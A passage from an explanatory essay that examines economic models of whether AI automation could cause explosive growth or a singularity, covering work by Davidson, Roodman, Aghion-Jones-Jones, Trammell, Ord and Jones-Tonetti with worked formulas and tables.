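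Roodman's model also fits recent growth poorly. Its median growth rate for 2020 is about 7%, while world output had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades. The model bases its forecast on the size of the economy and treats any shortfall in growth as temporary and due to chance, so growth jumps back to the rate the model predicts for an economy of that size as soon as the simulation starts.

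With Roodman's Φ of 1.56 and growth of 3.5% in 2019, the one-line formula puts the singularity at roughly 2070 instead of 2047.

Davidson built a more careful version, which he calls the growth multiplier model. He divided history into periods in which output grew by 60% and calculated how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time output has doubled. To project growth, the model starts from the current rate, draws one of these past changes at random, applies it to the next period, and repeats. Today's slow growth therefore lowers the projected rate in every later period, which moves the median date from 2043 to 2082.

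Davidson then gave older periods less weight, so that a change observed in 1820 counts about half as much as one observed in 2000. This puts the median date for explosive growth at 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036. A steeper discount, under which a change in 1820 counts only 5% as much, delays the median by 190 years. Davidson rejects discounts that steep because they make the forecast depend almost entirely on the last 50 years.

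Davidson discounts the older data moderately, and he accepts that this may be an unhappy compromise between two cases. If the fall in birth rates changed how growth works, data from before 1880 may have little bearing on an economy that can't yet turn extra output into more workers, and a steep discount would be appropriate. If AI restores this link between output and workers, the same data become relevant again.

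Davidson also thinks that the growth multiplier model overcorrects, since some return to the longer trend is likely. If AI becomes able to replace workers, he would trust a projection somewhere between his model and Roodman's, which puts the median between 2043 and 2082. That range includes 2066 but doesn't favor it over the other years. The projection assumes that acceleration can start immediately. If AI needs another 30 years before it affects growth, Davidson would move his median from 2082 to about 2110.

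### Davidson's probability for 2100

Davidson puts the probability that explosive growth begins before 2100 at about 30%, defining it as world output per person growing by over 30% a year for more than ten years. He gives about 40% to growth slowing below its recent range, 25% to growth continuing much as now, and 8% to a smaller acceleration. These figures don't add up to 100% because he rounded them. He warns that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60% for explosive growth, and claims only that the probability is above 10%.

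Davidson builds his estimate from separate probabilities rather than directly from a historical curve. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely, which would leave time for growth to respond before 2100. He gives an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, partly because models with the ideas loop explain the long acceleration well, and a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. Multiplying 0.45, 0.8 and 0.75 gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total close to 30%.

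The estimate is therefore very sensitive to AI forecasts, and Davidson made his in 2021. With his other numbers unchanged, the estimate would be 60% if such AI were certain to arrive by 2080 and 2% if it were certain not to.

One objection Davidson considers is that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, since no large country has sustained much more than 10%. He replies that the same reasoning would have failed before. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and each rate was unprecedented at the time.

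That reply shows that unprecedented growth is possible, but it doesn't help predict when that growth would happen. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises tenfold when the time left until the singularity falls to a tenth. If the growth rate went from 0.3% in 1400 to 3% in 1900, the singularity should have come around 1955.

Davidson takes the slowdown since 1970 more seriously. World output has grown by a factor of 5.4 since then without growth speeding up. Output grew much less during earlier slowdowns, by a factor of only 1.7 from 200 BCE to 1000 CE and not at all between 1200 and 1400. Those slowdowns ended and the acceleration resumed, which might suggest that this one will end too, but he infers from the difference that its cause is probably systematic rather than bad luck.

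World totals also understate how long the pause has lasted. Countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, which raises world growth without any advance at the frontier of technology. In the leading economies, growth has been steady for about 120 years, while output has risen 10 to 15 times. Davidson judges that this departure from the hyperbola is two to three times as large as the one in the world data. World output can't accelerate for long unless output in the leading economies does too, because the other countries eventually run out of technology to copy.

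Other objections are that bottlenecks could hold back growth in an AI economy. Some work might still need humans, for instance if people insist on a human carer or priest. Regulation, slow physical experiments and the supply of materials could also limit growth. Davidson thinks such bottlenecks could prevent an explosion, but gives less than even odds that they would keep annual growth below 30%. He points out that Chinese output grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, that managers already run companies growing at 30%, and that one country willing to remove the obstacles might be enough for an explosion. He adds that he spent very little time on bottlenecks.

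## What growth theory requires for an explosion

Restoring the loop in which more output leads to more workers and more ideas would make growth explode only if the loop outweighed whatever slows growth, such as ideas becoming harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) examines when that happens. It treats AI as a continuation of past automation, which allows it to use the historical record to constrain its model.

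The answer depends on whether machines take over production, research or both.

### When machines make all the goods

Adding machines without adding workers soon adds little output. For example, a workshop with three machinists has little use for a tenth lathe. That limit would disappear if machines did all the work of production, including building more machines.

Suppose every £1 of machines then makes 50p of output a year, and their owners reinvest a fifth of it. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% a year, and output grows with it. Growth is five times today's rate, but it stays at 10%, so there is no singularity.

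Now suppose technology also improves by 2% a year for unrelated reasons. After 35 years, every £1 of machines makes £1 of output, and the stock grows by 20% a year. After 70 years it grows by 40%. Output growth passes 30% after about 52 years and keeps rising without limit, which makes this a Type I explosion.

### When machines do the research

Automated research can produce a Type II explosion, with a definite singularity date, but only if the returns to research are high enough. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures these returns in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* as r, the number of times the technology doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

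Consider a fixed stock of computers that does all the research on AI software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to efficiency, A. Total research to date, R, therefore grows at a rate proportional to A. Since A is proportional to R^r, each extra unit of research adds an amount proportional to A^(1−1/r), and multiplying the two gives

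dA/dt ∝ A^(2−1/r)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with Φ = 2 − 1/r. Efficiency becomes infinite in finite time only if r is greater than 1. If r = 2, then Φ = 1.5, and efficiency that starts out growing at 20% a year becomes infinite after ten years. If r = 0.5, then Φ = 0, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Ord derives the same balance in growth economists' notation, where the exponent is 1 + λ − β. λ is the gain from adding researchers, which is below 1 if they get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes if λ exceeds β. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

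Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy corresponds to a β of 3.1, or an r of only 0.32. With a fixed stock of machines, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the last, even if each doubling also doubled the number of machine researchers. Automating research may therefore do little on its own. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey finds that automating production alone would raise growth sharply, but automating research alone may not.

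The result changes if machines do both. Suppose a fixed share of the machines in the economy where their stock grows by 10% a year does research, with β at 3.1. Better technology makes the stock of machines grow faster, and more machines produce better technology. On the path where the two stay in step, technology starts out growing at 2.4% a year. It doubles after about 20 years, again after 10 more and again after another 5, and becomes infinite after 41 years in total. Steeper diminishing returns delay this singularity but never prevent it. If β were twice as high, it would arrive after 72 years.

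Output in this economy starts growing at about 12% a year and follows a hyperbola with a Φ of only 1.2. A jump in growth when full automation arrives can therefore lead to a singularity in about 40 years even with weak feedback. That is almost the same wait as in the 2066 illustration, which uses a Φ of 2.25.

### When some tasks still need people

Both kinds of automation look much weaker if a few essential tasks still need people. Aghion, Jones and Jones draw on the "cost disease" described by the economist William Baumol, who observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. If the slow sectors are essential, they limit growth in the whole economy.

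Suppose machines do half of all tasks, people do the other half, and each group initially receives 50% of income. The table shows what happens as the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays the same.

| Machines | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Machines' share of income if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2× | 141 | 133 | 33% |
| 10× | 316 | 182 | 9% |
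| 1,000× | 3,162 | 199.8 | 0.1% |

With σ at 1, more machines always add a useful amount of output, but with σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 200, however many machines there are. Eventually another machine adds almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks.

Automating more tasks raises the ceiling, but only full automation removes it. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time the share of tasks that need people halves, so cutting that share from a half to a quarter raises the ceiling from 200 to 800. If the share shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year, which resembles ordinary growth. A 30% annual rise would require the share to shrink by about 12% a year.

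The same arithmetic applies to research. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If each project needs a fixed amount of every task, and AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before. Making AI infinitely fast would only reduce that to 50%. If AI instead did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project would take 19% as long as before.

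So output can reach a singularity only if every essential task is automated or automation of the remaining tasks keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how close the economy is to either condition with a simulation based on past automation.

### Feedback between sectors

A single value of r leaves out large differences between fields. Research on computer chips has had far higher returns than research in general, and better chips also help researchers in every other field. Davidson and colleagues therefore model several research sectors, in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others.

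Automation strengthens two loops in this network. In the technological loop, better software and chips provide more AI researchers, who improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the work for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express this condition in terms of money, saying that growth explodes if every dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

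Whether the condition holds depends on labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. For diminishing returns, the model uses estimates by Bloom and colleagues and, for AI software, by Ho and colleagues.

A simplified version shows how these numbers combine. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%. If AI did all the work in production, the workforce would then grow by a further 1%, because 1% more workers eventually make 1% more output, which buys 1% more chips. For illustration, assume round figures, on the same basis, of 0.5% for general research, 5% for chip research and 1% for software research. Growth explodes if these four figures, each multiplied by the share of that sector's tasks that AI performs, add up to more than 1%.

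If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, the total is 7.5 times that share, so the threshold is 13.3%, close to the 13% that Davidson and colleagues calculate in their full model. Most of the total comes from chip research. If humans still did all of that research, AI would have to perform 40% of the tasks in every other sector. The low threshold therefore depends on the returns to chip research staying as high as they have been.

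Growth speeds up well before the threshold. The next table uses the same illustrative numbers and assumes that growth would be 2% without AI.

| Share of tasks that AI performs in every sector | Eventual growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 8% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 7.2% |
| 12% | 18% |
| 13% | 70% |
| 14% | no limit |

In the full model, automating 8% of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating another five percentage points makes it explode. These are long-run outcomes, and an economy near the threshold approaches them slowly. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to reach infinite output.

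Their best-known projection is a singularity within six years. It comes from a simple simulation that fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors. In the illustrative version, fully automating software contributes exactly 1%, which alone would give steady growth, and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere adds 0.3%.

The wait is short largely because AI is already improving so fast. According to the same summary, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If a technology's efficiency triples every year, a Φ of only about 1.15 is enough for that efficiency to become infinite in six years. With the same Φ, an economy growing at 2% a year would take about 330 years. The six-year wait therefore depends on AI progress carrying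 over to the rest of the economy, and the simulation leaves out the bottlenecks that could prevent this.

The 13% threshold also leaves them out, because it assumes a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, growth in the AI workforce weakens the feedback, an effect that Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening. For example, if σ is 0.5 and AI performs 14% of tasks, it might start with 14% of the total income of human and AI workers. Once the AI workforce doubles, its share falls to about 7.5%, well below the threshold, and the explosion stops.

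The May 2026 version of their paper adds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI automates new tasks fast enough. In this example, AI would have to take on 19% of tasks by the time its workforce doubled. If that workforce grew as fast as AI computing power has grown, AI would need to learn those extra tasks in seven months and then keep automating at a similar pace. The claim is correct as theory, but the result then depends less on the strength of the feedback than on the speed of automation, which the 13% calculation takes as given.

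### How many researchers can work at once

These models also assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second identical research team only repeats the first team's discoveries. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

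Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. A good simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and in his model the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools to coordinate them.

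The outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. In the earlier software example, r is 2 and efficiency becomes infinite after ten years. That date holds if each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If that number rises by only 68% with each doubling, Φ falls to 1.25 and the wait becomes 20 years. If it rises by 41%, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. Measurements of r would look the same in all three cases as long as researchers were scarcer than the tools to coordinate them, which Trammell thinks has usually been true until now.

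More computers can't remove the constraint by running every experiment at once. An AI model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. Many computations also have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them.

AIs doing research may still be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records instantly and new copies need no training. Trammell expects this to bring a large jump in how many can work together, but a single jump wouldn't keep up with an AI workforce that kept growing. He also accepts that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by choosing better experiments. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he objects mainly to forecasts of its date. Few people have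 studied how much adding researchers helps. He suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### How long each round takes

Ord argues that the generation time must fall rapidly towards zero. This argument depends on a model in which improvement comes in separate rounds, each lasting one generation time.

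He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all future rounds add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The improvements from all those rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity requires both that the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and that their gains in capability add up to infinity. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an astronomical number. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to capability, because those gains still add up to infinity.

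In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. In Ord's account, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose, though, that each doubling must take at least a month, because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first five doublings take just under four years, as before, and from then on speed doubles every month. By the end of the fifth year, computers are more than 250,000 times as fast as at the start, but their speed never becomes infinite.

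Ord expects something similar in practice. Redesigning the software around an AI model may take seconds, but improving its training takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements quickly. He describes a plausible path on which growth speeds up as machines replace human researchers, settles at a high constant rate when rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and slows as capability nears a ceiling.

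Acceleration is therefore weak evidence of a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never become infinite. Whether capability becomes infinite depends on its whole future path, and measurements can cover only part of it.

A singularity date for an AI benchmark also can't be used as a date for an economic singularity. For example, an AI system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. That is physically possible, but it would not mean that intelligence was infinite, let alone economic output.

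### Very fast growth without a singularity

An economy can grow by more than 30% a year even if none of the conditions for infinite output hold. Machines that build machines are enough if they are productive and their owners reinvest heavily. In the example where £1 of machines makes 50p of output a year, reinvesting 60% of output instead of 20% gives 30% annual growth with no improvement in technology.

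Rapid automation could also cause a single large jump in output. If output rose tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year. The same gain spread over 40 years would average only 6% a year. The pace of automation can therefore determine whether growth is explosive, even if it doesn't affect how much richer the economy eventually becomes. AI might also do valuable things that no person can do, in which case estimates based on replacing workers would be too low.

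One of the main arguments against fast growth is that some inputs, such as land and energy, are hard to expand quickly. How much this matters depends on σ. Suppose land and natural resources receive 5% of income and their supply is fixed. If σ is 1, an economy with a thousand times as many machines still gets 71% as much output from each one, so growth slows only a little. If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level unless new technology reduces the need for land and natural resources.

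A cap on output at 20 times its current level would allow several doublings, and a period of growth above 30% a year, before it took hold, but it would still rule out a singularity. Natural resources' share of income has stayed steady, which is mildly reassuring because a binding shortage should push that share up. But this hasn't been tested at 30% annual growth, because no economy has yet grown that fast.

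Regulation and caution could either delay explosive growth or prevent it. A ten-year delay in approving robots would postpone it by about ten years, while a permanent rule that people must perform some essential task would leave a weak link in place. Competition between countries makes such a rule harder to maintain, though governments could agree on one if they thought the risks were serious.

### The knife-edge objection

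Economists distrust knife-edge results, which hold only if a parameter takes one exact value. A sceptic can object that forecasts of a singularity have a similar weakness, because they depend on whether Φ is above or below 1, and nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell 1.05 from 0.95.

The usual reply to this objection is that steady exponential growth is the knife-edge case, because it needs a Φ of exactly 1, whereas an explosion needs only a Φ above 1. On this view, if AI strengthens the feedback at all, it would be a remarkable coincidence for Φ to equal exactly 1.

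But growth can be steady without any such coincidence. In the standard model by the economist Charles Jones, ideas get harder to find, and a growing population supplies the extra researchers needed to keep progress steady. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and β is 3.1, technology settles at growth of about 0.3% a year. With a different β, it would settle at a different constant rate. In the sector model, growth also ends up constant if the share of tasks automated is below the threshold, as the table shows. Delays also allow growth to keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, which Ord regards as the default.

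The objection is right about dates when Φ is near the threshold. An economy that starts out growing at 2% a year reaches its singularity after 1,000 years if Φ is 1.05, and never if Φ is 0.95. Yet once output has grown tenfold, annual growth is 2.2% in the first case and 1.8% in the second. A small error in Φ can therefore change the projected date from a specific year to never, while hardly changing anything that people alive today would notice.

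The objection is much weaker far from the threshold. In the illustrative sector model, full automation brings the total to 7.5%, against the 1% needed for an explosion. If every number behind that total were half as large, it would still be 3.75%. Errors in measuring diminishing returns could change the predicted date of an explosion, but they are unlikely to rule one out. A forecast based on full automation therefore depends mostly on whether full automation will happen, while one based on 14% automation is sensitive to these errors.

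### What decides whether there is a date

The following table separates the conditions that can rule out a singularity from those that only change its date. The waiting times are for the economy in which machines make the goods and do the research, and output becomes infinite after 41 years.

| Condition | Can it rule out a singularity? | Effect on the date otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Some essential task always needs people, and σ is below 1 | Yes | Slow automation of the last tasks delays it |
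| Ideas get harder to find, and only research is automated | Yes, if r is 1 or less | Lower r means a longer wait |
| Ideas get harder to find, and production is fully automated too | No | Doubling β changes 41 years to 72 |
| Researchers can't all work at once | Yes, if coordination improves too slowly | A milder limit lengthens the wait |
| Each round of improvement takes some minimum time | Yes, in the strict sense | Little effect on when growth passes 30%, if the minimum is short |
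| Owners reinvest less of their output | No, as long as they reinvest something | Halving the share changes 41 years to 82 |
| Full automation comes later | No | Moves the date by about the length of the delay |

The effect of diminishing returns to research depends on what else machines can do. While people still make the goods, steep enough diminishing returns can prevent an explosion. Once machines make everything, even steep diminishing returns only delay it, and the remaining weak links matter more.

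If the minimum time for each round of improvement were a few weeks, the calculated date would still be a good approximation. If it were ten years, because each round required new mines, power stations and chip factories, growth would level off long before that date, and the date would be a poor guide to when the economy changed.

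## A simulation built on past automation

Whether growth explodes depends largely on how quickly machines take over the essential tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how quickly this has happened by estimating how much automation has added to American productivity since 1950. They then put the results into a growth model and run it forward.

### How the task model works

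In the model, production requires a fixed list of tasks. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a farmer can't make up for unplanted seed by tilling more soil. Inventions provide new ways of doing the same tasks. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then used an ox and a plough, and now use GPS-guided tractors.

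A hypothetical bakery can mix dough by hand or by machine. A worker costs £15 an hour and mixes enough for 30 loaves. A machine rents for £10 an hour and mixes enough for 20, so dough costs 50p a loaf either way. If the machine improves slightly, the bakery will switch to it but save almost nothing at first. The savings grow because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. If its productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster, then after 20 years the dough costs about half as much as it would by hand, at the same wages and rental prices.

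The question of how much past growth came from automation therefore has more than one correct answer. The switch itself contributes nothing. In their February talk, Jones and Tonetti put the contribution at around half. The March version of their paper asks what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had never used them for any new task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. (Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional workers and machines.)

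In that imagined economy, machines become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, and people become the bottleneck. The capital share falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42%. The estimated loss is smaller in other sectors, at 28% in farming since 1950 and from 20% (computers) to 57% (motor vehicles) since 1987 in the four industries that the paper examines.

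### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

Official statistics don't record what share of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature on each sector, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They call this measurement "heroic".

They begin by asking ChatGPT for a list of 100 to 150 tasks that have been essential to a sector since at least 1950. People must in principle be able to do every task on the list, even if machines do it now. A second prompt asks what fraction of each task machines performed at ten-year intervals. The prompts require reputable empirical sources and rule out theoretical papers on economic growth. The automated share is the average of these fractions across all the tasks.

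For private business, the share of tasks that are automated rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

Jones and Tonetti use this rate to work out how fast machines have improved:

- When machines take over a task, workers concentrate on the tasks that are left. With σ at 0.3, each 1% fall in the share of tasks that need people raises the effective productivity of labour by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43%. An automation rate of 1.7% therefore raises it by about 2.4% a year.
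- The effective productivity of labour actually grew by 2.3% a year. This leaves −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of improvement.
- Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, which is 1.3 points more than that remainder. The difference comes from machines improving faster than people, but only on the tasks that machines do, which account for about 35% of costs. The gap must therefore be about 1.3/0.35, or 3.7 points a year. Unrounded figures give 3.6.

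In every sector Jones and Tonetti examine, machines' productivity at tasks has grown faster than workers'. The gap ranges from 3.2 percentage points a year in farming to 9.5 in computers. Workers show so little improvement because the underlying data already remove the effect of better education. They point out that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950.

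These figures are minimums only if the tasks that machines take over need at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is reasonable, but they have not tested it.

The ChatGPT estimate is much less secure. If the true automation rate were half that estimate, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 for private business and would be negative for software. Jones and Tonetti warned in January that the estimate was the "weak link" in their results. In their January slides, they mention Google's Gemini as a check, but two language models trained on similar texts could easily make the same mistakes. They also plan to repeat the exercise many times to calculate margins of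 error, which would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are right. The published prompts need correcting too, since the one for motor vehicles instructs ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms have automated each task.

### Making part of the economy infinitely productive

Before running the full simulation, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks receive a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

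(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Suppose AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which the paper takes to be half of what workers are paid for, or a third of the economy. Then 1/(1−s) is 1.5. With σ at 0.3, the exponent is 0.43 and output rises by 19% (the paper gives 18%). With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by 50%. With σ at 0.75, the exponent is 3 and output rises by 238%.

The formula assumes that the other tasks carry on exactly as before, but people who no longer had to do cognitive work could move to other jobs. If they all moved and were as good at the new work as the people already doing it, the remaining human tasks would have twice as many workers. The last column of the table shows the gain in that case.

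| σ | Infinite productivity in software (2% of the economy) | In all cognitive work (a third of the economy) | In all cognitive work, if its workers move to other human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |

Moving workers more than doubles the gain when σ is low, but output stays finite. In slides from May, Jones says that infinite software would make the economy just 2% richer. That figure assumes a σ of 0.5. With the March paper's σ of 0.3, the gain would be less than 1%.

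A one-time gain can still bring fast growth for a while. According to the January slides, a 50% rise in output over a decade would add around 5 percentage points a year to growth, or about 4 with compounding. The formula also leaves out any effect on research. Infinite software would surely help scientists and engineers improve other machines, and the full model is meant to capture such feedback.

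### Running the model forward

In the full model, a fixed share of output funds research, which produces ideas. These ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better. Firms then hand more tasks to machines, output rises, and more money goes to research. Because research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, automating production automates research as well.

Jones and Tonetti run this model with two sets of inputs. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. In both cases, people initially improve by 0.5% a year, a number Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection to fit the small remainder in their historical estimates.

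If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady 2% growth. In the computer case, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. Income per person is more than seven times the steady-growth level by 2050 and becomes infinite before 2060.

The final outcome also depends on the last few tasks, about which past data say almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti therefore try three possibilities.

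| What happens to the last human tasks | Eventual capital share | If AI continues past patterns | If all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation: machines take over every task by some date | 100% | Growth explodes, but not this century | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Vanishing: the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never gets there | About 36% | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Growth explodes |
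| Incomplete automation: 3% of tasks always need people | 0% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve |

Even with incomplete automation, the economy would become much richer before growth slowed. If the tasks that need people accounted for 5% of income, infinite productivity in all other tasks would multiply output by 3.6 when σ is 0.3 and by 20 when σ is 0.5.

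The baseline is the vanishing case, in which some tasks always need a person, but their share keeps falling, so they don't impose a fixed ceiling. Growth then explodes only if Φ is above 1. The value of 0.95 for a continuation of past patterns therefore rules out an explosion, but only in this case. If machines eventually took over every task, growth would explode even at the historical pace of private business.

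### Where the two values of Φ come from

In the vanishing case, Φ comes from a formula:

Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_people + θ_machines × s/(1−s))

As before, λ is the gain from additional research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and β at 3, so in the long run ideas grow a third as fast as research spending. The two θs are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. The long-run capital share is s, and dividing it by 1−s accounts for the additional machines bought with higher output.

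If AI continues past patterns, θ is 0.5 for people and 4.13 for machines, and s/(1−s) is about 0.57, so Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95. In the computer case, θ for machines is 9.96, which raises Φ to 2.06.

Because a Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1, small changes in the inputs can greatly change the projected growth rate. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives the 19% in the table, while a Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. With the other inputs unchanged, Φ would pass 1 if the capital share settled at 38% instead of 36%, and would be 1.16 if the share stayed at its 2023 level of 42%.

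The March draft may contain an example of this sensitivity. The long-run capital share equals 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ describes how much machines' ability varies between tasks. With the draft's reported μ of 3.46, the capital share would be 41% and Φ would be 1.13, enough for an explosion. With 3.93, which the draft lists as the value of a neighbouring parameter, the capital share would be 36% and Φ would be 0.95. The two values were probably swapped in the table, in which case the reported Φ is correct.

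### How much depends on σ

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation for Φ that uses quantities closer to the data:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at tasks + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth in total output

If AI follows past patterns, people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and total output grows by 3%. With σ at 0.3, the approximation gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. In the computer case, where the automation rate is 4%, it gives about 2.

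Suppose σ is 0.5 and everything else stays the same. Then 1/(1−σ) is 2 instead of 1.43, and Φ is (0.5 + 2 × 1.7)/3 = 1.3, so an economy that was on the borderline now explodes. The one-line formula for a singularity date still puts the explosion 167 years away if income per person starts out growing at 2%. According to the same approximation, any σ above about 0.32 pushes Φ past 1.

This is only an illustration, because changing σ also requires recalibrating the model. At a σ of 0.5, for instance, the same historical data imply that machines improved 6.2 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in the January version of the paper, so its Φ of 1.40 shows what a full recalibration can produce. Other inputs also differed, including the starting growth rate, but the result is in the same direction.

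Economists don't know σ precisely. The March paper cites a review of earlier research that favours 0.3, one recent study that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and another that finds 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates all measure how easily machines can replace workers in general. Some of that replacement happens when firms automate new tasks, so σ between tasks should be lower. This supports a value at the low end, but it doesn't show that σ is 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.4.

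The share of income that goes to computers is further evidence for a σ below 1. Chips now hold some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily substitute cheap computing for other inputs, its share of income should have risen. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3%. Jones and Tonetti see this as the expected result when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. It is good evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI that can take over whole jobs, because the share would then also depend on how many new tasks computers could do, not just on how cheap they became.

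### Why 23 years becomes 40

In the computer case, income becomes infinite after about 23 years under the one-line formula and after about 40 years in the simulation. Growth would already differ by 2030, at 7.6% under the formula and 6.1% in the simulation. By 2040, it would be 38% under the formula and 9.6% in the simulation.

In the one-line formula, growth speeds up as soon as the economy gets larger. In the simulation, it speeds up only after the larger economy has paid for research, the research has added to the stock of ideas, and firms have bought the better machines that result. Jones and Tonetti treat the 23 years as a rough approximation because their system has two dimensions and the formula has one.

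Their starting values show how large the delay is:

- Research spending grows as fast as total output, which is 5.2% a year in the computer case (4.2% per person plus 1% for population). Ideas start out growing at 1% a year, and each 1% added to the stock of ideas makes a given amount of spending 3% less effective at keeping that growth going. So the growth rate of ideas rises by only 5.2 − 3 = 2.2% in the first year, from 1% to about 1.02%. On the one-line path, the growth rate of income rises by 4.5% in the first year, from 4.2% to about 4.4%.
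- The stock of machines is worth 2.5 years of output. Firms invest a fifth of output, which adds 8% to the stock each year, while 5% of it wears out. Machines therefore start out growing at 3% a year, well behind output.

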